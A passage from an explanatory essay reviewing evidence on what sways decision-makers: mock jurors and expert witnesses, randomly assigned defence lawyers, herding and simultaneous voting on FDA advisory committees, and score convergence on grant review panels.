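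None of these jurors deliberated. Cooper and colleagues point out that discussion could either reduce or increase the influence of an expert's CV. Jurors might realise they had been relying on the CV and return to the evidence, or those who had followed the science might give way to jurors who were impressed by the CV.

Discussion could also turn a small effect on individual jurors into a large effect on verdicts. Suppose that jurors form their first impressions independently, and that a jury finds for the plaintiff whenever at least seven of its twelve members lean that way at the start. If half of all jurors lean towards the plaintiff, 39% of juries will find for him. If a likeable expert raises the share of jurors who lean his way to 55%, the share of juries that find for him rises to 53%. A five-point shift among jurors, which these experiments were too small to detect, would become a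 14-point shift in verdicts. Real deliberation is less mechanical, but finding no effect on individual jurors does not rule out an effect on juries.

The mock jurors differed from real ones. Participants in the experiments by Cramer's and Parrott's teams were about 19 on average, and nearly a third of those in Younan and Martire's second study were psychology students at an Australian university. Nobody's life depended on their answers, and real stakes might make jurors concentrate harder on the evidence, although concentrating harder would not give them scientific knowledge they lack.

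Finally, these cases have no known right answer, so the experiments can't show whether an expert's manner made jurors less accurate. Varying the quality of the evidence, as Younan and Martire did, partly makes up for this, because jurors should trust a good assessment more than a careless one, whatever the truth about the defendant.

### Random assignment of defence lawyers

Studying real trials avoids the artificiality of these experiments, but clients and lawyers usually choose each other. A famous lawyer may win often because clients with strong cases can afford her or because she turns down weak ones. Researchers therefore look for courts that assign lawyers more or less at random, so they can separate the lawyer's effect from the strength of the case.

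Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 people who were charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005 and could not afford a lawyer. A clerk assigned every fifth defendant to the public defender, an organisation with salaried staff. For the others, a judge appointed private lawyers paid by the county. The two groups had similar backgrounds and criminal records.

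Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defender had a conflict of interest. At formal arraignment the public defender represented 59.2% of those first assigned to it and 15.5% of the others. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the selection problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by their original assignment and scaled up the difference. For life sentences, the calculation without further adjustments is:

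(26.2% − 19.5%) / (0.592 − 0.155) = about 15 percentage points

To estimate the effect of actually having a public defender, Anderson and Heaton divide the difference in life sentences between the two groups by the difference in how many had a public defender. This works if the original assignment affected outcomes only by changing who represented the defendant. After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, they estimate that public defenders reduced the rate of life sentences by 16 percentage points, or 62% of the rate for people assigned private lawyers. They also estimate that public defenders cut expected prison time by 24% and murder convictions by 19%. The estimate for convictions is the least certain, because without the adjustments it is half as large and could easily be due to chance.

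Courtroom persuasion explains at most part of these very large effects. Having a public defender raised the share of defendants who pleaded guilty by 21 percentage points, from a base of 28%, but hardly changed the share found guilty of at least one charge. Anderson and Heaton interpret this to mean that public defenders persuaded more clients to accept a lesser charge and so avoid a life sentence. About a quarter of defendants also chose trial by a judge alone, so in many of these cases no jury heard the lawyer.

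Preparation differed too. The public defender put two lawyers on every case, with investigators and its own money for expert witnesses. A private lawyer got a flat $2,000 for preparing a murder case that went to trial. Lawyers in comparable federal cases typically spent 436 hours preparing, and for that many hours Philadelphia's flat fee would come to less than $5 an hour. A jury that acquits because a lawyer found an alibi witness is responding to better evidence, not being swayed by the lawyer.

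The public defender's clients did win a larger share of the cases that went to trial, as the figures on pleas and convictions imply. Their lawyers may have been better speakers, or may have sent only the promising cases to trial. Anderson and Heaton say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data, because nobody assigned defendants at random to plead guilty or go to trial.

Studies elsewhere also find that the lawyer matters, though usually less. Yotam Shem-Tov compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer, and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compared public defenders in Las Vegas with one another, since their office assigned them cases at random. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience spent 17% less time behind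 bars than clients of a first-year lawyer. Abrams and Yoon suspect that plea bargaining accounts for part of the difference.

The clearest evidence that lawyers can help without persuading a jury comes from minor criminal cases in Texas. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) compared 180 court-appointed lawyers who received cases by rotation, and measured each lawyer's quality by how often charges were dismissed. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 53%. The results suggested to the researchers that good lawyers did better in work before trial, such as dealing with prosecutors. More experienced lawyers and those from better law schools got fewer dismissals, whereas Abrams and Yoon found that more experienced lawyers did better,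 so neither experience nor law school is a dependable measure of skill.

Studies that directly measure lawyers' performance in court have produced little evidence. Shinall (2010), in *Slipping Away from Justice*, defined skill as what a lawyer brings to the courtroom apart from the strength of the case, including rhetoric, tactics and legal knowledge. She found that skilled prosecutors won more convictions, while the skill of defence lawyers made no significant difference. But lawyers were not randomly assigned to cases, and a prosecutor's office may give its best lawyers particular kinds of case.

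Shinall also describes a 1986 study by Daniel Linz, Steven Penrod and Elaine McDonald that came closer to isolating delivery. They sent students to watch 50 real trials and rate how articulate, enthusiastic and informative each lawyer was, and they also asked jurors for ratings. None of the ratings predicted who won. With only 50 trials, however, the researchers were likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.4 or more, a very strong influence for a lawyer's manner to have on a verdict.

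## What sways a drug advisory committee, and did simultaneous voting help?

Jurors deliberate in private, so researchers rarely see how a real jury reached its verdict. FDA advisory committees meet in public, and the agency publishes full transcripts and the members' votes. The FDA also switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, so researchers can compare votes from before and after. There is fairly good evidence that members used to copy one another's votes to some extent. It is much less clear whether patients' testimony sways them, or whether simultaneous voting has led to better advice.

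### How a meeting runs

The FDA consults a committee on its hardest cases, such as a drug whose trials gave conflicting results. Weeks before the meeting, members receive the company's account of its evidence, often more than 100 pages long, and a detailed critique by the agency's scientists. The meeting usually lasts about eight hours. In *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, Zuckerman (2025) writes that the company presents for about two hours, the agency's scientists for one or two, and members of the public for one. That leaves about three hours for the committee's questions, discussion and votes. Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit and has taken part in hundreds of these meetings, adds that some members seem not to have read most of the material. Those members presumably rely most on what they hear at the meeting.

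Committees usually have between 6 and 18 voting members but can have up to 30 (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*). Standing members serve for four years, and the FDA adds temporary ones with relevant expertise. Members vote on questions the agency sets in advance, such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. The agency usually takes their advice. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Chan and Markou) reports that it followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. Unanimous cases are probably easier, so this gap doesn't show that unanimity itself persuades the agency.

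Members can question both the company and the agency's scientists, whereas grant reviewers cannot question applicants. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) tried to estimate the value of this questioning, using transcripts from 2007 to 2020. In their model, each answer makes members more or less confident in the product, and members keep asking questions until enough of them want to vote. They estimate that cutting the time for questions would generally make recommendations much less accurate. However, their software learned to recognise a favourable answer from the reasons members gave for their votes. If an answer persuaded members without telling them anything useful, the model would still count it as information, so the estimate can't distinguish members learning something from members being swayed.

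Members also tend to vote in line with the FDA's own reviewers. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, found that members were 18 percentage points more likely to vote yes when the reviewer was favourable than when the reviewer was neutral, and 14 points less likely when the reviewer was unfavourable. The reviewers may have persuaded the members, but both groups had studied the same trials and could have reached the same view independently.

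### Patients' testimony

Zuckerman writes that many companies recruit and train people to speak in the public hour, and that most of these speakers are patients desperate for a cure. Many committee members have told her that they voted for products of doubtful effectiveness because they didn't want to seem indifferent to the patients. That would be sway in the strict sense, since wanting to look compassionate has no bearing on whether a drug works. But this is second-hand evidence from a campaigner, and members who felt no such pressure had no reason to tell her so.

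Patients can also give a committee information relevant to a drug's merits. Someone with a fatal disease knows which small improvements matter in daily life and how much risk is worth taking to get them. A member who accepts weaker evidence after hearing this may be judging well.

The case of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys, shows how hard it is to measure the effect of such testimony. In April 2016, dozens of patients, relatives and doctors urged a committee to support the drug, although its main trial had included only 12 boys. A narrow majority of members still found the evidence insufficient, but the FDA approved the drug that September. Nobody knows how many members would have supported the drug without the testimony.

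None of the studies by Chan and Markou, Newham and Midjord, or Canen and Iaryczower isolates the causal effect of patient testimony. Comparing drugs that attracted many speakers with drugs that attracted few would not isolate it either, because patients are most likely to turn out when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and members then have sound reasons to accept more uncertainty. The FDA could learn more by asking members to record a provisional vote just before the public hour and another just after it. The difference would show how much the testimony changed their votes, but not whether they had responded to facts or to sympathy.

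Members may feel more pressure because their votes are public. The FDA rejected secret ballots in its 2008 guidance on voting because it thought the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa suggest another reason, the fear that members with ties to drug companies will favour those companies. A secret ballot would protect members from pressure by an emotional audience, but it would also hide votes cast in return for a company's support.

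### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until the summer of 2007, committee members voted aloud one at a time, in seat order, so each could hear the earlier votes and any reasons given for them. Few wanted to go first. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." At a 2001 meeting, the last voter remarked that the count was already 5 to 2, so his vote could not change the result.

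Pressure for reform grew after the Vioxx scandal. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 over its risks, but in February 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 to let it back on the market. The New York Times then found that 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics already suspected that committees agreed too readily, and that this helped the industry.

Under the new procedure, members discuss the question, vote at the same time, and explain their votes only after the count. At first they usually voted by raising their hands, and later by pressing buttons. Under the FDA's guidance, chairs should also draw out every member's concerns before the vote and allow no discussion of the question during it.

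That last rule matters because members used to attach conditions to their votes. Four of the 17 votes for Vioxx were "yes, but" votes, according to Urfalino and Costa. One of the four members wanted a lower dose, and another would have allowed the drug only for children. Without these four votes, the count would have been 15 to 13 against the drug. Silent voting removed the ambiguity, but it forced members with conditional views to choose yes, no or abstain. Abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1% in the meetings that Urfalino and Costa studied.

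### How much did members herd?

A member can have a good reason to follow earlier voters. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right, and that each member's own reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. A member whose reading says no should then think there is a 20% chance that yes is right. But if two colleagues have already voted yes, each relying only on their own reading, the odds become:

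(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 to 1 in favour of yes, or 80%

After two members vote yes, the third would do well to vote yes too, but the FDA then learns nothing from her vote about her own reading of the evidence. The next member sees three yes votes and may take them for three independent opinions when there were only two. If this continues, a committee can vote unanimously based on the opinions of its first two members.

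Newham and Midjord built a model on this reasoning with two types of committee member. One type considers only the question and their own reading of the evidence, while the other, the herd type, also considers earlier votes. Both vote yes if they think the chance that yes is right exceeds a threshold, which the researchers estimate at 58%.

Newham and Midjord used 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014 to estimate how common each type is. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't see one another's choices. Extra agreement in the sequential votes, and particularly the order in which it appears, indicates herding. They estimate that around half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or roughly one vote per question on a committee of 12.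 The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually agree with what a member already thinks or are too evenly split to outweigh it. An earlier version of the study, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, estimated that 46% of members considered earlier votes and that 17% of these herded, which is about 8% of all members.

Temporary members were more prone to herding than standing members (55% compared with 38%), possibly because people who attend often become surer of their own judgment. But the FDA adds temporary members for their special knowledge of the case, so it may need their independent opinions most.

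These estimates probably count some persuasion as herding. Members who voted in turn often gave their reasons, and a good argument may have changed a later voter's mind. The model doesn't account for arguments, so it would count that vote as a herd vote. Urfalino and Costa looked at the few cases in which members openly switched votes before the count closed, and concluded that comments and renewed discussion had prompted the switches more than the earlier votes had. In one case, a member switched from no to yes because his colleagues had voiced the same reservation that had made him vote no.

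Other members do seem to have conformed. At a 2003 meeting on a lung drug, one said that on his reading everyone should answer no, but he would say yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", provided there were follow-up studies. Most members who voted against their own view would not have announced it, so we can't tell from the transcripts how common this was.

### Less copying or better discussion?

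Chan and Markou think simultaneous voting changed the discussion as well as the vote. A member who expects to hear the others' votes before casting her own can learn their views without effort. If everyone votes at once, she has to ask the others for their views beforehand.

They tested this on 1,091 votes from 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. Adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members, they estimate that the change itself reduced the chance of a unanimous vote from 44.5% to 32.1%.

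The researchers used software to measure how varied the discussions were. It places each word at a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A meeting that covers many subjects produces a widely scattered cloud of points, and the volume of the cloud is the meeting's score. Scores were clearly higher from 2008 onwards than up to 2006. Members also spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions that addressed another voting member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

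When Chan and Markou added the diversity score to their analysis, it accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect of the voting procedure was nearly as large as the part attributed to discussion, but it was imprecisely estimated and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that herding is at best an incomplete explanation, but the data are compatible with herding having accounted for most of the fall or for none of it.

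The 52.5% figure also depends on the hard-to-check assumption that nothing else makes discussions more varied and votes more divided. A drug with an unusual mixture of benefits and risks would do both, whatever the voting procedure. The score measures the spread of vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to how much members learned from each other. The average increase in variance along each dimension was small, about 3.3%, and the spread shrank slightly along the five dimensions where the words varied most.

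Herding plays a larger role in Newham and Midjord's model. In their simulations, which involve no discussion, herding raises the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 17 points. In their data, the share fell by 19 points, from 48% under sequential voting to 29% under simultaneous voting. Their model can therefore explain most of the fall without any change in discussion, while the other team attributes half of it to discussion. Before-and-after voting records can't show which explanation is right, because both predict fewer unanimous votes.

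The end of spoken conditions may also explain part of the fall. Chan and Markou count a vote as unanimous only if nobody abstains. If 15 members all favour yes but each has a 4.1% chance of abstaining, at least one will abstain 47% of the time, compared with 7% at the old rate of 0.5%. This exaggerates the effect, since abstentions probably cluster on questions that would have divided the committee anyway. Abstentions are also unlikely to explain most of it, because Newham and Midjord found a similar fall when they analysed yes and no votes. But some members who once said "yes, but" may now vote no, which would break up unanimous votes in both datasets without any change in herding.

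The committees still mostly agree. In a smaller comparison of 38 votes before the change and 83 after, Urfalino and Costa found that unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of votes in which at least three-quarters of members agreed was nearly the same, at 69% before and 71% after. In these meetings, simultaneous voting seems to have revealed one or two dissenters on committees that broadly agreed, but rarely a deep split.

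### Did the advice improve?

More dissent is useful only if it improves the advice, so Chan and Markou checked what happened to 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted withdrawals for safety or effectiveness reasons, as well as boxed warnings, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a label.

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
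|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger wording of an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The seemingly large fall in withdrawals is based on only 11 drugs. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 18% of the time. If two of the six drugs withdrawn in the earlier period had stayed on the market, the withdrawal rates would have been 5.7% and 3.4%.

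The earlier drugs have also been on sale for longer, so their problems have had more time to emerge. If every drug had the same small chance of withdrawal each year, and researchers had followed the earlier drugs for twice as long, then 8.6% of the earlier drugs leaving the market would correspond to about 4.4% of the later ones, even if the committees' advice had not improved. Chan and Markou allow for this by comparing the risk of withdrawal for drugs of the same age. Their estimate still suggests a lower risk after 2007, but it is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from an almost complete end to withdrawals to a sevenfold increase.

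The fall in first boxed warnings is better evidence. It is much larger than chance would normally produce, and it remains significant after adjusting for how long each drug had been on sale. But the FDA decides when to issue these warnings, and its practice may have changed. It put a boxed warning on 39% of the earlier drugs at approval and on 53% of the later ones. Committees may have become better at spotting dangers in advance, or the agency may have become more cautious after Vioxx and issued warnings at approval that it would once have added later.

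Committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they did not reduce these errors by rejecting more drugs. Without records on the rejected drugs, researchers can't tell whether committees now reject fewer good ones.

All the committees switched to simultaneous voting at the same time, so no control group kept voting in turn. Anything else that changed around 2007 could be responsible for a difference in voting, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that members' average expertise fell sharply after Congress in effect excluded experts with financial ties to the industry, although there was little sign that these experts had been voting in their own financial interests. Less expert members would probably disagree more often, even if members had never copied each other's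 votes.

Chan and Markou's results on unanimity and discussion held when they compared only the three years before and the three years after the voting change, when they compared meetings with the same chair, and when they looked at committees on which most members had served both before and after. These checks make a gradual change in the membership or the type of drug an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out another reform that took effect at about the same time.

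Simultaneous voting probably made votes more independent, and there are some signs of better discussion. The evidence that it prevented bad approvals is weak. But the procedure takes almost no effort and members can still explain their votes afterwards, so a committee doesn't need proof of fewer drug withdrawals to adopt it.

### The first person to speak

David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee examined one panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, according to Gaffney (2013), in *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* This seems at first to contradict the evidence on herding, because later members who follow earlier ones might be expected to end up in the majority.

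The two findings are compatible because Broniatowski and Magee considered only votes that were not unanimous. In a committee of three where the second member always copies the first and the third votes independently, any split vote leaves the third member alone in the minority. Herding by some members can therefore put independent members who vote later in the minority. If every member herds, the vote is unanimous and is excluded from the data.

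Later speakers were also more often in the minority in meetings with simultaneous voting, although that result was only just significant (p = 0.045). Members who vote simultaneously have still heard each other talk, so the first to speak may win over colleagues before the vote. Broniatowski and Magee studied a single panel and did not assign the speaking order at random, so their finding needs confirmation. Gaffney suggests that the FDA could randomise the order. The first speaker would still have an advantage, but it would not regularly go to the same seat.

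Committees often vote on several questions in one day, so the result of one vote can also influence later ones, even when members vote simultaneously. A member who finds herself alone in her vote on a drug's effectiveness may give way when the committee votes on approving it. This does not undermine Chan and Markou's comparison, because their main results hold when they use only the first vote of each meeting.

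### Should the committees vote at all?

Some meetings end without a vote, typically those about the design of a trial or a draft guideline. The FDA's guidance describes votes as useful for decisions on products because every member answers the same question. A vote also makes it awkward for the agency to ignore its advisers. Zuckerman recalls that Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, told a group of non-profit leaders he disliked the criticism the agency received for approving products that a committee had voted against.

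Califf's complaint has some merit. A count of 7 to 6 is easy to report as a defeat, but readers learn almost nothing from it about why the members disagreed or how sure they were. The 2005 vote on Vioxx was recorded as support for the drug, even though several of the members who voted in favour wanted to restrict it severely. The agency also has to weigh matters that a yes-or-no question leaves out.

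A discussion without a vote gives more power to the people who talk most. Someone has to summarise what the committee thought, and a forceful member or the chair can influence a summary more easily than a vote count. Quiet members may never state a conclusion. If Chan and Markou are right about incentives, members who know they must vote without seeing each other's votes also have more reason to question each other beforehand.

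Members could instead score a product on a scale, as NIH grant reviewers do. In 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, discussed having FDA advisers vote from one to nine on each question. A supporter argued that safety and effectiveness are matters of degree, and that the FDA should want to know how strongly its experts hold their views. The committee found the idea intriguing but "too novel and formalistic", and preferred votes that force each member to decide. The FDA could record a score and a yes-or-no vote at the same moment, and would then know whether members were confident or doubtful when a single vote decided the result.

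### Panels chosen to agree

In 2025 the FDA began to replace some of this procedure with what it called expert panels. That July, twelve experts chosen by the commissioner, Marty Makary, gave short presentations on whether hormone therapy for menopause still needed a boxed warning, and recommended removing it. In November the government announced that the warnings would be removed. Makary said the change was "based on" the panel (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*).

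These panels lasted about two hours. The experts didn't vote or deliberate together, and the FDA did not screen them for conflicts of interest in advance. The public could watch but not speak. MedPage Today's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics* describes a meeting that the FDA had announced only days earlier, held in a room with few seats that was full of the panellists' supporters and some of their patients.

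Makary defended his panels as more spontaneous but still robust, and called traditional committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive". Advisory committees are slow, and Zuckerman concedes that the FDA has sometimes seemed to pick their members to get a particular result. But conflicts of interest are a poor argument for panels with less screening. Makary's format also saves much of its time by cutting the company's and agency's presentations and members' questions, which are how a committee tests a claim.

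Zuckerman's main objection is that nobody at the menopause meeting challenged the case for removing the warnings. Speakers cited studies that were outdated, too small or done on rodents, and no agency scientist was there to present the other side. At an advisory committee meeting, FDA reviewers largely fill the role of an appointed opponent. C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Harvard, argue that the agency sought advice after it had already decided what to do. The panel may still have been right that the warnings should go. But if the commissioner chose the speakers for their known views, their agreement adds little support for what he already believed.

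Daval and Kesselheim also think the panels may be illegal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires agencies that seek a group's advice to give notice, meet in public and publish documents. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the law applies when people advise as a group, but not when they advise as a collection of individuals. The FDA's website said that "individual experts" on a panel might offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim suspect this wording was meant to exploit the distinction. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher who was not involved in their article, told Craven that the panels are probably unlawful, but that few people would gain enough from a lawsuit to bring one.

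The choice of members can also weaken a traditional committee. Before the July 2026 meeting on peptides, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some of the advisers promoted these products. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The votes that Fidler reported were so close that one or two appointments could have decided them. Simultaneous voting stops members from copying each other, but it doesn't help if they made up their minds before the meeting.

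The FDA's official position has since moved back towards advisory committees. Makary resigned in May 2026, and on 30 September the FDA, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new voting members. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December. Sara Brenner is his successor as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), and she will take over the search and the choice of new members.

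## Do independent ratings before the meeting keep grant panels steady?

Members of an FDA committee vote at the same moment, but only after listening to each other for hours. Grant panels ask a few reviewers to score each proposal alone before the panel meets. These scores preserve independent opinions, but they don't do much to steady the panel. At NIH, only three members score a proposal in advance, and they announce their scores to everyone else before the discussion begins. Researchers know much more about how panels then come to agree than about whether they agree on the right answer, because rejected projects rarely go ahead.

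### Three reviewers and a room of listeners

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how an NIH panel reaches its final scores. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their scores. The other members score privately, but the panel expects anyone who scores outside the range of the announced scores to say so.

Because the applicant is absent, the influential advocate is often an assigned reviewer, and the range adds to that reviewer's power. If one member of a 20-person panel changes a score by three points and nobody follows, the panel's average moves by only 0.15. But if the 17 unassigned members all score at the average of the three assigned reviewers, the same change by an assigned reviewer moves the panel's average by a full point. Real members fall somewhere between these two cases, though *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier,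 Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members as anchoring their scores to those the assigned reviewers declare.

### Scores without reasons

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how experts respond to a colleague's score when they hear no argument for it. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to judge 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. The reviewers worked online and anonymously, and scored each proposal from 1 to 8 (best). In 393 reviews, they then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had made up these scores, placing the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score. In 30 control reviews, the reviewers only saw their own scores again. All reviewers could then change their scores.

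Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of cases after seeing the artificial scores, and in none of the control cases. It made no difference whether the scores supposedly came from life scientists in a similar field (46.5%) or from data scientists (47.2%). Reviewers were no more likely to follow scores from their own discipline than from another. Nobody could see who had changed their score, so embarrassment can't explain the changes, and the reviewers seem to have treated the scores as information.

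Real scores from competent colleagues are information, so the 47% is not an error rate. When two equally reliable reviewers disagree, the best estimate is halfway between their scores. According to *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, an earlier draft of the study, the middle of the artificial range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score. Reviewers moved their scores by about half a point on average, less than a fifth of the way to that middle. If the artificial scores had been real, the reviewers would have given their colleagues too little weight.

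Convergence is also harmless if every reviewer moves the same fraction of the way to the average. Suppose three reviewers give scores of 2, 5 and 8, and each moves halfway to the average of 5. Their scores become 3.5, 5 and 6.5, but the average is still 5, so the panel makes the same decision. The decision can change when some reviewers move more than others, as they did in this experiment. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Yet the highly cited reviewers' initial scores were no closer than other reviewers' to the rest of the scores for the same proposal. Agreement is only a rough check on accuracy, since the majority can be wrong, but this result offers no reason to give the most cited reviewers more influence.

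Reviewers also changed low scores less often than high ones. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad scores only 24% of the time. Suppose a bold proposal gets an 8 and a 1, and reviewers who change their minds move by one point. Its average would fall from 4.5 to about 4.3, while the average of a safe proposal with two middling scores would stay roughly the same. Teplitskiy and colleagues worry that this leads committees to prefer cautious science. But a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw is right to keep a low score even if others liked the proposal, and the researchers couldn't tell these reviewers from stubborn ones.

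Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews a later paper by the same team that adds a second competition, with 92 reviewers and up to $50,000 per award. In the pooled data, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.75 points after seeing lower artificial scores and raised them by 0.43 after seeing higher ones. Among reviewers who began in the middle of the scale, with room to move either way, the changes were 0.62 and 0.56 respectively. The asymmetry therefore comes mostly from the ends of the scale, which weakens the case for a general bias towards bad news. Boudreau also calls the convergence nearly universal, because reviewers moved towards the artificial scores in 99.7% of cases. But that figure seems to include reviewers who kept their original scores, as more than half did in the first competition.

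Small changes can still matter when a funder has few awards to give. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of the six winners would also have won under the revised scores. The study's design exaggerates this effect, because reviewers who gave top scores could only see lower ones, which pushed the leading proposals down. Across all 47 proposals, the rankings before and after the changes correlated at 0.89.

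### Panels that agree with themselves

Real panel members also hear each other's reasons. If discussion brings out a proposal's merits, separate panels should agree more closely after discussing it. Pier and colleagues tested this with four panels made up of 42 scientists who had grants from the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH. An experienced NIH official ran the meetings. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real applications, and each application had three assigned reviewers per panel.

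The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Scores compared | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

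Members of the same panel came to agree much more, but different panels still disagreed. One application began with average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 in three panels and finished with 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1. The best score at NIH is 1, so the first panel had turned against an application that the other two still liked.

The apparent fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. The top row of the table covers all 25 applications, while the other rows cover only those that the panels discussed. Among discussed applications, agreement between panels was already −0.012 before the meetings, so discussion hardly changed it. The gap between the panels' average scores for the same application did widen, from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). But the panels discussed only applications with good preliminary scores, so those scores could not differ much before the meetings. It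 is safer to conclude that discussion did not bring the panels closer together. All the applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the panels had to distinguish among good proposals, which is harder than weeding out bad ones.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the doctors in each pair agree more with each other, but it did not increase agreement between pairs.

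In Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers, matched by expertise, between two panels that judged the same 65 grant proposals. Boudreau reports that the panels' agreed scores matched each other no better than the averages of the scores two reviewers had given before each meeting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, both methods scored 0.23. The panels' agreed scores differed by two or more points for 26% of proposals, compared with 14% for the averages. Averaging has an advantage on this second measure because the average of two scores is less often extreme. But even if the two methods are only equally consistent, the funder could have skipped the meetings without losing consistency.

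*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, a study of a large EU fellowship and training scheme, provides counter-evidence. Reviewers' independent scores agreed closely with one another and with the scores that groups of about three reviewers settled on together. When reviewers already agree, a meeting has little room to improve or worsen their scores. The high agreement might reflect clear differences between the proposals, or a shared idea of what a good proposal looks like.

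### Talk about scores

Part of the convergence in the constructed panels came from talk about the scores. Pier and colleagues recorded 71 remarks of this kind, in about half an hour of talk altogether. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of them, and in the other 15 someone challenged a reviewer's score, for example by observing that the reviewer's comments were "meaner" than the number.

Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (correlation 0.98). The correlation between reviewers' explanations of their own scores and score changes was only 0.11. Both figures come from eight data points from four meetings, so they are tentative. A disputed application may also attract both challenges and score changes without one causing the other.

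In one panel, a remark from the chair quickly changed three reviewers' scores. All three had announced a final score of 4 when the chair commented that the panel had raised serious concerns for such a good score. One reviewer switched to 5, and the other two immediately did the same, though nobody had added any evidence about the application. In another panel, the same application also started with a preliminary average of 3.0, and its average stayed there.

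The chair may still have been right, since a reviewer who lists serious flaws and gives a generous score is being inconsistent. A panel also needs to agree roughly on what a 4 means. But if each panel decides this for itself, an applicant's score depends on which panel reviews the proposal. The chair's panel gave an average final score of 3.8, while the other three averaged about 3.2.

### Who speaks first

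If panel members follow whoever opens the discussion, a chair could sway a decision by choosing that person. Older laboratory studies suggested that group members do follow the first speaker. In one from 1987, the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the members' combined initial opinions did. But the first speakers had chosen to go first, and confident, energetic people may both speak first and win arguments, so speaking first may not be what swayed the group. The link between speaking order and votes on the FDA device panel has the same weakness.

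At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers decide which papers to accept, Stelmakh and colleagues randomly chose which reviewer would open the discussion of each paper. About three reviewers first wrote separate reviews of each paper, then read one another's reviews and the researchers' reply, and discussed the paper in writing. For 755 papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to join. For another 789, they reversed the order. Neither the reviewers nor the senior scientists overseeing them knew about the experiment.

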